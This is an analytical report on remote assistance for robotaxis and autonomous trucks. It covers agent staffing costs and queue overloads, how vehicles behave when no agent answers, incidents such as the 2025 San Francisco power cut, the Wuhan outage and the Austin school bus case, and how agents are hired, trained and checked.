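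The cost is lower using Waymo's figures. At 340 miles per agent-hour, an agent paid $18 an hour costs 5.3 cents a mile, or 53 cents per paid trip. The real wage is unknown, and $18 leaves out offices, training, supervisors and payroll taxes, but about half of the agents are in the Philippines, where pay is presumably lower. Even at twice that cost, remote assistance would add up to about 11 cents a mile, compared with $1.20 for a human driver who earns $18 an hour and averages 15 mph.

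The savings per car shrink quickly as each agent supports more cars. At $18 an hour, one agent on duty around the clock costs $432 a day. Shared among 20 cars, that is about $22 per car, and among 43 cars it is about $10. Doubling Waymo's ratio would save only another $5 per car per day. Vogt similarly wrote in 2023 that there was no huge cost benefit in reducing assistance much below 2 to 4%. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* also argued that calling for help a few times an hour didn't hurt commercial viability.

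Recent figures from China are consistent with this, though they don't include a staffing ratio. Pony.ai says that its robotaxis in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now earn more than they cost to run. 刘 (2026) reports in *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？* that the company counts seven kinds of cost per car, including pay for remote assistants and ground crew. Depreciation is about half of the total. 虎嗅网 reports that one of the company's newest cars in Shenzhen earns up to 394 yuan a day. If the cars cover their costs on that income, remote assistants, ground crew, electricity, cleaning, repairs, insurance, parking and data together cost less than about 200 yuan per car per day.

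A robotaxi company can cover the cost of each car and still not make a profit. For now, remote staff are a small part of that problem. Pony.ai spent 403 million yuan on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, more than its revenue of 299 million. Its finance chief has said that it needs 40,000 to 50,000 robotaxis before it generates cash, and it had 2,768 at the end of September.

Remote agents could account for a larger share of a company's costs as its fleet grows, because research costs can stay roughly level while the number of agents has to rise with the number of cars. A fleet of 50,000 would need 2,500 agents on duty and about 10,000 on the payroll at Cruise's best ratio, or about 1,160 on duty and 4,700 on the payroll at Waymo's. The difference of more than 5,000 jobs gives a company that size a strong incentive to run its control rooms with as few spare agents as it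 can.

The incentive is weaker when measured per mile. In the example of 1,000 vehicles, keeping 50 agents on duty instead of 36 costs about $6 per car per day at $18 an hour. Waymo's vehicles average about 190 miles a day, so the 14 extra agents would add roughly three cents a mile. With 50 agents, the fleet's need for help could rise by two thirds before the queue became unstable, compared with one fifth with 36 agents.

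## Is the vehicle safe when nobody answers?

A request for help can go unanswered because the data link fails or because every agent is busy. The companies told Markey a good deal about lost links but very little about busy agents, although a shortage of free agents held up Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025.

### What the companies want their vehicles to do

A vehicle that gets no answer has three basic options. It can keep driving until it finds a good place to stop, pull over at the nearest space, or stop where it is. Driving on keeps the road clear but relies on software whose reading of the scene may already be unreliable. Stopping in the lane is the worst option for the traffic behind, though it is the easiest manoeuvre for the software.

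| Company | If the link fails | If the link works but nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway | The same |
| Motional | Moves to a safe position or stays in one, and stops | Not stated |
| Nuro | Comes to a "safe state" | Not stated |
| Waymo | Drives on to find an appropriate place to pull over | Keeps making its own decisions, but may wait at dark traffic lights |
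| Zoox | Can drive without the link, and can pull over by itself | Not stated |

May Mobility and Tesla did not describe either case in their letters. Aurora's commitment is the clearest because it applies when a specialist fails to respond "for whatever reason", as Interiano put it. Nuro's "safe state" could mean any of the three options. Motional promises in its letter a controlled stop "as appropriate for the roadway", which could include stopping in the lane.

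Waymo told Markey in a letter that a car which loses contact can carry on safely until it finds somewhere to pull over. Less than three weeks earlier, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that cars which ask for confirmation at a dark traffic light wait until an agent has dealt with the request. Both statements can be true, but together they suggest that a car with no connection might get out of a junction sooner than a car with a good connection and no free agent.

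### A safe stop in a bad place

SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition allows a vehicle to stop in its current path. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard that a stop must meet. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car awaiting help is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition. If it simply pauses in a live lane "in a way that a human driver would not", Level 3 is arguably the better label.

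Stopping in the lane is sometimes the best choice available, for instance when the steering has failed or a narrow street has no free kerb. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for this fairly well, since a person would stop there too. But it doesn't justify a car sitting at a dark junction for several minutes with nothing wrong with it.

A stopped car is unlikely to hit anything, but another vehicle may hit it, and it may block an ambulance. These risks depend much more on the road than on the car. A five-minute stop poses almost no risk on a quiet street with room to pass, but on an elevated expressway it exposes the passengers to fast traffic from behind. The number of stopped cars also matters. Drivers can go round one robotaxi, but five at the same junction may block it, and a developer that assesses stops one vehicle at a time will miss that risk.

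### How a safety case treats remote help

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer lists the hazards, explains how each is controlled, and gives evidence that the controls work. Remote assistance can be part of this argument in two ways.

Suppose the hazard is a car stopped in a freeway lane. If the developer's analysis relies on an agent to get the car moving within a minute, the mobile network, the staffing and the agent's judgement all become safety measures, and the developer needs evidence that they are reliable. If the analysis doesn't rely on an agent, the developer doesn't need that evidence but must show that the car is safe alone, wherever it is likely to stop and for as long as it might stay there.

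The first approach needs a lot of evidence. If a fleet's safety depends on a prompt answer once every 10,000 miles, and one answer in 1,000 comes too late, the fleet will average one unprotected event every 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would have one about every two and a half weeks. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is late, its operator would have to answer about 3,000 safety-critical requests in a row on time, which would take seven or eight weeks.

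Even then, the calculation wrongly assumes that late answers are independent. A power cut or a network fault can delay hundreds of them on the same evening. Two quiet months with a perfect record are very weak evidence about what would happen on such an evening.

None of the three standards that bear on this sets a maximum response time or a minimum number of agents. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems installed in the vehicle. It covers a dead modem but mostly not an understaffed control room. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is not good enough for the situation. It applies to a car that won't cross a dark junction without an answer, since the car's sensors, computer and modem may all be working.

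UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, is the closest fit. It centers on the safety case and covers the people and operations that a product's safety depends on. But it leaves the developer to choose and defend the targets, so a company could follow it and still plan for a much smaller surge in requests for assistance than actually occurs.

Most of the companies that addressed the point told Markey they had taken the second approach. Aurora has a safety requirement that a missing answer should not affect the safety of the truck. Motional wrote that it does not use remote assistance "as a failsafe". Zoox wrote that its agents don't have to respond in real time to avoid a collision.

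Waymo's position is less consistent. It also says that the ADS drives safely by itself, yet its letter calls requests from cars that could confidently proceed "a helpful safety redundancy". After its cars drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026, Waymo included more remote assistance capability in its recall remedy. A company can reasonably use people as an extra layer of protection, but once remote help is part of the remedy for a safety defect, it's hard to argue that the reliability of that help is only a matter of customer service.

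### Does stopping show that the cars depend on people?

Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles seek a minimal risk condition when they cannot reach an agent in time. His office treated this as a concession. It argued that if a car effectively stops operating until the connection returns, it relies on timely information from a person to get through a dangerous or uncertain situation. The office added that the companies assume the car can get off the road without help.

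Motional, by contrast, said it brings a disconnected vehicle to a safe state "out of an abundance of caution" and so that staff know what the fleet is doing. This is plausible. A building manager may take a lift out of service because its emergency telephone is dead, even though the lift can move without it. A robotaxi company likewise has good reasons to avoid carrying passengers it can't talk to or leaving a car on the road that couldn't report a crash.

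If a car was driving normally when the link failed and then pulled over, the stop shows only that the company doesn't want disconnected cars in traffic. If the car was already waiting for an answer and couldn't continue without one, it depended on a person, at least to finish the trip. It depended on a person for safety only if it was waiting somewhere dangerous.

Markey's office overstates what a car's stop after a lost connection can prove, but its second point is strong. The companies' argument holds only if the cars reliably reach a harmless place by themselves, and no company told Markey how often its cars do. The companies could settle much of the dispute by publishing where the car stopped and how long it stayed there after every lost connection and every late answer from a remote assistant.

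### Cruise, August 2023

Long before the power cut, in the months leading up to August 2023, San Francisco officials documented dozens of cases in which driverless vehicles stopped unexpectedly and impeded traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

On the evening of 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic for roughly 15 minutes. Cruise said phones at the Outside Lands music festival had congested the mobile network and delayed its contact with the cars. The festival was in Golden Gate Park, several miles from North Beach, so keeping the cars away from the crowd would not have been enough to prevent the stoppage. Cruise said it was working on a solution, but it lost its driverless permit two months later.

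### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut, December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. According to Waymo's filing to the utilities commission, some traffic lights were dark by noon, and for several hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. the company began to call cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

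By then the cars were already blocking emergency crews. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one was keeping a fire truck from reaching an active fire on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stop from which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Some news reports wrongly described these as 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. That total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the trouble at dark traffic lights, though Waymo did not say by how much.

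Waymo emphasised that more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on autonomously. But a car that waits ten minutes for an agent's confirmation and then crosses the junction also counts towards that figure. It shows that few cars needed a person to retrieve them, but it isn't evidence that they could do without an agent's answer.

For the rest, Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks and two cars that first responders moved, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, recorded Waymo's explanation that the surge in requests had delayed both the hotline and the answers to cars. The hotline was therefore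 overloaded at the same time as the remote help it was supposed to back up.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also hit mobile networks. Smith initially speculated that lost connections might have caused the jams. Waymo attributes the jams to the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections in its filing, so it remains unknown how much they contributed.

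The software did what Waymo had designed it to do, and the rule it followed had worked in smaller power cuts. Koopman told Fortune that the event was a failure of operational management rather than of software. That seems mostly right, because Waymo had five hours between the first dark signals and the surge, and then took almost another hour to suspend the service. But the design also contributed, because it let cars wait in a junction with no apparent time limit.

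### Baidu in Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). At least 100 robotaxis stopped, according to a traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

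*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service didn't answer, and after about half an hour an automated voice blamed a "network issue." The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

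Other passengers had mixed results with the emergency button. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reports that one passenger reached a person within seconds, learned that the network had failed, and got out. ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another pressed the button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time, and the passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

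The police blamed a "system failure" without saying which system. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once suggested they had lost their connection to Baidu's servers, rather than a fault in the driving software. Zhu added that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states outright that the lost connection triggered a minimal risk routine that stopped the cars where they were. This is the most likely explanation, but FintecDaily found that Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its fixes by September.

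Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. If that account is accurate, the car was mechanically able to move all along and stayed in traffic because of how Baidu designed its response to the fault.

Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan, and it returned in early August in three outlying districts. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Authorisations resumed in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). A draft national standard completed in June would require an ADS to cope by itself when communications are unstable or remote help fails.

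### Waymo on the Fourth of July, 2026

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic around a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the event, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Others stopped in travel lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. Some sat for hours until their batteries ran down and tow trucks took them away. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that Waymo blamed extreme congestion, and ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026) also mentions unplanned road closures.

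None of these accounts mentions overloaded remote agents, and it may not have mattered if they were overloaded. An agent can't recharge a battery or find a way through a solid jam. Once a car's battery is flat, the car needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. The useful time to act was earlier in the day, when Waymo could have kept cars with little charge away from the event or stopped taking bookings near it.

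Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that Waymo's cars sometimes travel in a long line, and if the first can't handle a situation, "the rest turn into paperweights". Lurie asked the state to make companies prove that their cars are ready for large crowds before deploying them.

### Why one cause produces so many requests

In a power cut, requests for remote assistance are no longer independent. Every fleet car in the area meets unlit traffic lights, and because the cars all run the same software, they are likely to request help for the same reason. Human drivers vary more. Some cross too boldly and some too timidly, but they don't all stop and wait for help from the same office.

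A simple example shows how quickly the waiting builds up. Suppose that 500 cars share 35 agents, and that each session takes 30 seconds. On an ordinary day each car asks for help after 20 minutes of driving, which keeps the agents busy about a third of the time. Then the lights go out, and each car asks after two minutes of driving. The agents can now never catch up, and the average response time settles at

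$$R = \frac{N \times s}{c} - D$$

where $N$ is the number of cars, $s$ the length of a session, $c$ the number of agents and $D$ the driving time between requests. The first term is how long the agents take to get round the whole fleet once. Here that is 500 × 30 ÷ 35, or 429 seconds. Subtracting the 120 seconds of driving leaves a response time of just over five minutes, and about 360 of the 500 cars are standing still at any moment.

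The same example can be used to compare remedies.

| Change | Response time | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | 360 |
| Twice as many agents | 1.5 minutes | 220 |
| Half as many cars | 1.5 minutes | 110 |
| Cars ask a quarter as often | 0.5 minutes | 30 |

These numbers are invented, and the real situation could be worse because stopped cars create jams, which produce harder requests and longer sessions. Smith also says the industry sorts and assigns requests poorly, which can make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. For example, a queue that handles requests in order of arrival might leave a car blocking a fire engine until last.

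### Comparing the remedies

Spare staff are the most flexible remedy because they can help with any problem, including those nobody predicted. But in the example, doubling the number of agents still leaves 220 cars standing. A company would also have to pay the extra people on every quiet day or find them within minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents but could not say how many people it had hired for surges.

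Letting the cars decide more for themselves works best in the example, and it would also help if the network failed. This was Waymo's main response to the power cut. Waymo also set up an alert that warns staff when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase.

The drawback is that nobody catches the mistakes the confirmations used to prevent. Even if just one unconfirmed crossing in 1,000 went wrong, 7,000 crossings would include seven bad ones. During the power cut, police officers took over some junctions, where treating a dark light as a four-way stop is the wrong rule. Waymo's recall of November 2026 covered junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand, so this danger is real. A more cautious option would be to limit the wait, so that a car that gets no answer within, say, 30 seconds turns off or pulls over as soon as it safely can. This could clear the junction, though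 it wouldn't get the passenger home.

If a centre loses power, a backup centre can take over its requests, but it doesn't help when both are already full. Waymo has four sites and reassigns work automatically. Zoox has several sites, and Aurora and Tesla have two each. All of Motional's agents work in Las Vegas, and all of May Mobility's work in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A backup centre wouldn't have prevented the jams in San Francisco. It might not have helped in Wuhan either if the fault was in the servers that every centre would have used.

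Taking cars off the road reduces both the queue and the number of obstacles, so it works better than hiring in the example. Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available when its agents are too busy. Withdrawing cars is harder once a power cut has begun, because they have to drive home through the same dark junctions, and in December the depots had lost power too. Waymo eventually told its cars to park and returned them in waves.

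Waymo acted sooner when a storm flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026. It tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*). Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). One of them blocked the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets.

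## How are remote agents qualified, and does the vehicle catch their errors?

An answer that reaches the vehicle within seconds can still be wrong. Companies try to prevent this by choosing and training their agents carefully, and they say the ADS would reject unsafe advice anyway. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for this work, so companies in the United States largely set their own. (California has some training requirements, which Zoox says it meets, and Germany sets qualifications for its technical supervisors by law.)

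### Hiring and training

All seven companies that wrote to Markey generally require a driving licence. Aurora also wants at least five years of driving history, Waymo wants five years with a clean record, and Tesla wants a US licence held for three years. Motional makes an exception for a few agents who can't get a licence because of a physical disability, according to Markey's office. This seems reasonable, since a person who can't work the pedals may still understand a street scene well.

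A driving licence shows that someone once learned the rules of the road, but it is weak evidence that they can interpret an unusual scene on a screen. Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which is closer to the task. The other letters contain no mention of such tests.

The companies look for different backgrounds. Tesla prefers people who have worked in ride-hailing. Interiano writes that Aurora has retrained some of its former truck drivers. May Mobility requires experience in remote operations and strongly prefers a degree in a related field.

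Only Motional told Markey how long its training lasts, which is about 60 days. Its trainees take classes, practise on a closed course, and then work while an instructor watches. May Mobility's trainees start with a "multi-day bootcamp" and simulations. Those who pass go on to assist real vehicles on private roads under close supervision, and then on public roads.

According to Waymo's letter, agents prepare for its separate task tests by attending lectures, shadowing experienced colleagues, and practising on recordings of real events. They must recertify every six months. Testing by task suits such a varied job, but an agent described only as "certified" may have passed just the easiest test. Zoox gives extra training when it changes its tools or expands its service area. This is also sensible, because an agent's knowledge can go out of date within six months if the fleet enters a new city.

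### Shifts, breaks and supervision

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 7 hours 45 minutes, apparently excluding lunch | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including night shifts | Agents can log out when tired |
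| Zoox | Not stated | Regular breaks and lunch |

Motional and Nuro did not give their shift lengths. Aurora's 12-hour shifts are the longest reported, although US rules allow a human trucker to drive for up to 11 hours in a day. Whether 12 hours is too long depends partly on how often the trucks request help, which Aurora won't disclose. Specialists get tired if they handle a steady stream of requests, but they may also get bored and react slowly if they wait most of the night for one.

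May Mobility's scheduled breaks have an advantage over Waymo's more flexible system, because tired people are often poor judges of how tired they are. Waymo's agents can log out easily, but the company's letter doesn't give a minimum number of breaks.

Checks for alcohol and drugs also vary. Waymo randomly tests 45% of its agents every three months. If each draw is independent, an agent has about a 9% chance (0.55⁴) of going a year without a test. Tesla also tests at random, and Nuro tests regularly. Aurora screens applicants, but the only later testing it describes is on reasonable suspicion. May Mobility asks agents before each shift whether they are sober and rested.

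Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional records how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Companies need these times to plan staffing, but an agent scored on speed has a reason not to rewind the video. None of the letters explains how the company balances speed and accuracy.

The companies also respond to mistakes differently. Waymo imposes "instant decertification" until the agent has completed remedial training. May Mobility turns the event into a training simulation and counsels the agent, and may dismiss someone who keeps making errors. Interiano describes a broader approach at Aurora, which investigates how the error happened and may change its tools or procedures. This is more likely to prevent a repeat when the screen or the question misled the agent, because retraining one person doesn't stop the same screen or question from misleading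 others.

### What TÜV SÜD checked at Waymo

In 2025 the certification body TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme. According to Waymo's letter, the auditors examined training, working practices and cybersecurity, and spent several days observing one of the company's centres. They concluded that the programme followed AVSC's 2023 best practice. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

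The audit is good evidence that Waymo has a training programme and that staff followed it while the auditors were there. It is weaker evidence about the other three centres. The best practice came from an industry consortium. AVSC published its separate guidance on training in August 2026, so the audit could not have covered it.

Waymo doesn't report that the auditors measured how often agents give wrong answers. A well-run programme can still have an error rate that is too high for a large fleet. Suppose agents answer 100,000 questions about driving each week and get one in 1,000 wrong. They would give 100 wrong answers a week, even though, at 30 seconds per answer, the work would take only about 7% of the working time of 70 agents on duty around the clock.

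An auditor could measure the error rate by drawing recorded sessions at random and asking several experienced reviewers to answer the same questions without seeing the original answers. Waymo logs every interaction, so it should have the necessary records. As with late answers, the auditor would need about 3,000 sessions without an error to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. Each type of question would need its own sample, because correct answers about dirty seats are no evidence that agents can recognise a school bus's signals.

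### The dispute over the Philippines

About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in two cities in the Philippines. *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, confirmed at the February 2026 Senate hearing that some agents were there, and that Senator Markey, a Democrat, called it "completely unacceptable". Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Republican representative Buddy Carter also raised the concern.

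Overseas agents need a licence that the Philippine transport authority recognises, a clean driving record, and English at level B2, which is upper intermediate. Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive. CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) says some have backgrounds in mapping, vehicle electronics and driver assistance. That may be true, but Waymo's letter doesn't list such experience as a requirement.

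Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one because the rules of the road will almost certainly differ. This is a fair point about the minimum standard, since no other company routinely accepts a foreign licence. But traffic laws also differ between US states, and an agent licensed in Michigan may be assisting a car in Texas. That agent and one in the Philippines both need training on Texas rules, and a test would be better evidence that they know those rules than either licence.

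Markey has warned that hostile actors might take over an overseas centre, according to *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026). Markey's office adds that such centres may be subject to foreign law rather than American cybersecurity and data-protection rules. Waymo replied that agents use company-managed devices with hardware-based login, that it encrypts the links to its cars, and that it bans personal electronics from the operations floor.

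These measures should make it hard for an outsider to impersonate an agent. They offer less protection against an authorised agent who deliberately gives false answers. Such an agent could work in Michigan as easily as in the Philippines, but their location affects how easily American authorities could investigate or prosecute them. Markey's office describes the risk but gives no example of a security breach at one of Waymo's overseas centres.

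Jurisdiction seems to be the strongest objection to overseas agents. Outside vendors oversee Waymo's agents in the Philippines under the company's supervision, so an American court or investigator seeking an agent's testimony might have to deal with a foreign employer and legal system. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman worries that a robotaxi's designers and operators could both escape responsibility for harm that occurs after a remote agent helps the vehicle. Miller, who generally defends remote assistance, agrees that location matters for accountability and oversight.

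However, Waymo is an American company and keeps the logs. If the law holds the company responsible for its agents' advice wherever they work, an injured person doesn't need to pursue anyone in the Philippines. Koopman's worry is therefore mostly about unclear liability, which would remain even if Waymo moved every agent's job to Arizona.

Waymo's Event Response Team works only from the United States, so the overseas agents don't handle the crashes and police contacts where jurisdiction would matter most. They may still answer a question that seems simple but turns out to be very important.

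Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use agents abroad, while Tesla and Aurora emphasised that their agents are direct employees. Waymo told Markey that it would keep a mix of local and international staff as it expands, and it doesn't appear to have moved the work since. Proposed US rules on agents' location and licences could force a change, but they would not have prevented the best-documented mistake by a Waymo agent, who was working in Michigan.

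### Understanding a street in seconds

An agent from Waymo's pool may help a car in Phoenix and then one in San Francisco, without having followed either trip. If sessions last 30 seconds and the agent is busy half the time, the agent sees 60 unfamiliar scenes an hour. In each one, the agent has to work out where the car is, what it has got wrong, and which details matter, such as a flashing light or a person about to cross.

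The experiments with simulated requests described earlier measured time, workload and missed requests, but not how often people confidently gave wrong answers about what something meant.

*Learning from Disengagements* (2025) has some evidence on wrong decisions, though from remote driving. Safety drivers on board the cars intervened when a remote driver made a mistake. Lights that turned red as the car approached accounted for 7.65% of the interventions. In 71.4% of these cases, the remote driver made the wrong decision, by trying to cross or by braking too hard. In the other 28.6%, the remote driver reacted too late, too slowly or not at all.

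The percentages are consistent with as few as 14 red-light cases out of 183 interventions, so the split could easily differ in a larger sample. Nearly two thirds of the cases happened above 19 mph, when there was little time to decide, whereas an agent advising a stopped car has more time. Still, bad judgement caused more of these interventions than slowness did, which suggests that reducing link delay would not remove most of the errors. A driverless robotaxi also has no safety driver to correct them.

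Boredom can also reduce agents' accuracy. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more jumps within about half an hour. Continuously monitoring a robotaxi that rarely makes a mistake would be a similar task, which is a good argument for having agents answer requests instead. But answering requests can also become monotonous if almost every answer is the same.

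This matters most when the vehicle proposes a plan and the agent only has to approve it. Someone who has approved 200 good plans in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily "automation bias". *Introducing ROADS* could not show how strong this bias is in remote agents' work, because its simulator always offered at least one good path. A better test would include some scenes where every proposed path was bad and count how many people approved one anyway.

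The companies' own assurances may make this worse. If agents learn in training that the ADS will reject anything unsafe, they may check less carefully. The ADS may then proceed because a person has approved the plan, even though neither has checked it properly.

### The school bus in Austin

In the Austin case, the agent's answer was wrong and the vehicle accepted it. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no dividing barrier, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

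The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. Three human-driven vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. A fourth passed after the Waymo car sent its question but before the agent mistakenly answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, and the vehicle behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

The software's first decision was correct, and asking for help made the outcome worse. The car would not have broken the law if it had waited for the bus to leave. NTSB has not explained why the agent misread the scene. The passing traffic may have made the bus look inactive, or the agent may have answered too quickly, but both are guesses.

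Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US licence and why the car followed unsafe guidance. A licence probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent had to judge whether the signals were on, not what the law required. It matters more that the car followed the agent's answer, because agents will always make some mistakes.

The case is one of a series. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software, but more incidents followed in January. By then the Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents, none involving a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

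The NTSB has published a remote agent's answer for only one of these incidents. The software alone may have caused the others, so remote assistance shouldn't be blamed for the whole series. Peña says Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. The five people who passed the bus on East Oltorf Street make that more plausible, but checking it requires knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered.

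Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that NTSB is also examining a 25 March incident in which a Waymo car passed another Austin bus that had stopped for children. In early September, NTSB's account of the January case still contained only its March findings and no probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, which would be between early 2027 and early 2028.

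### The red light in San Francisco

An earlier case may have involved the same kind of error. One morning in January 2024, a Waymo car stopped at a junction in San Francisco, then moved forward while its light was still red. It detected a moped coming from the side and braked to a stop. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car without touching it. Waymo reported no injuries in its crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024).

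The public crash report doesn't mention remote assistance, so it doesn't confirm on its own that a remote agent caused the crash. Koopman writes that a remote agent supplied the colour of a traffic light in a reported Waymo mishap, and this is very probably the same incident.

If an agent did tell the car that the light was green, the ADS's check only partly worked. The car detected the moped and stopped before hitting it, as the companies say it should. But it had already entered the junction when it should not have, and the moped's rider had to react to it. Rejecting advice that late can't prevent danger caused by starting the manoeuvre.

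The case also shows that public crash reports are a poor way to find such errors. A report can leave out the agent's role, and near-misses and school bus violations may not appear in crash data. Still, May Mobility answered Markey's question about crashes involving remote assistance by pointing to its reports to NHTSA. Motional answered much more clearly that remote assistance had never caused or contributed to a crash or near-miss involving its vehicles.

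### What the ADS can check

The earlier cyclist and manhole examples showed that an ADS can check a suggested path more easily than an answer about what something means. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) uses the term "perception modification" for a remote agent's corrections to the vehicle's understanding of the scene. These corrections are hard to verify because they change the same understanding that the ADS uses for its checks.

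| What the agent tells the vehicle | What the ADS can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Follow this path | Whether anything is in the way | Whether the path is legal |
| That object is harmless | Its size, shape and movement | Whether it is really harmless |
| The light is green | Its own reading of the light, and cross traffic | An error in the reading it was unsure of |
| The bus's signals are off | Its own view of the lights and stop arms | The same |

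Miller gives the example of an agent who tells a car that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. The car checks whether it can see the left lane clearly and whether anything blocks it, and refuses the advice if it doesn't match what the car detects. This works well if the agent has overlooked a parked van, but less well if the road crew has reserved the left lane for oncoming traffic, because the empty lane looks the same as an open one until a car appears.

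When a vehicle requests help interpreting a scene, it may already have a fairly good estimate of the answer, and it can keep monitoring the lights or stop arms. The companies don't publish how much contrary evidence the vehicle needs to reject the remote agent's answer, but in Austin an extended stop arm evidently wasn't enough.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that the ADS does not need remote assistance for anything safety-critical or sensitive to delay. The claim fits the Austin case in a narrow sense, because the car could have stayed where it was while it waited for an answer. But the question was still safety-critical, because acting on a wrong "No" could take the car past children boarding a bus.

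In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman calls the safety case for agents who only give hints "fundamentally broken". In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman objects to letters that imply remote staff have no responsibility for safety. That objection is right, but using agents who only give hints can be made safe enough in principle. A developer would have to treat wrong answers as a hazard, measure how often they occur, and show that the vehicle catches enough of them.

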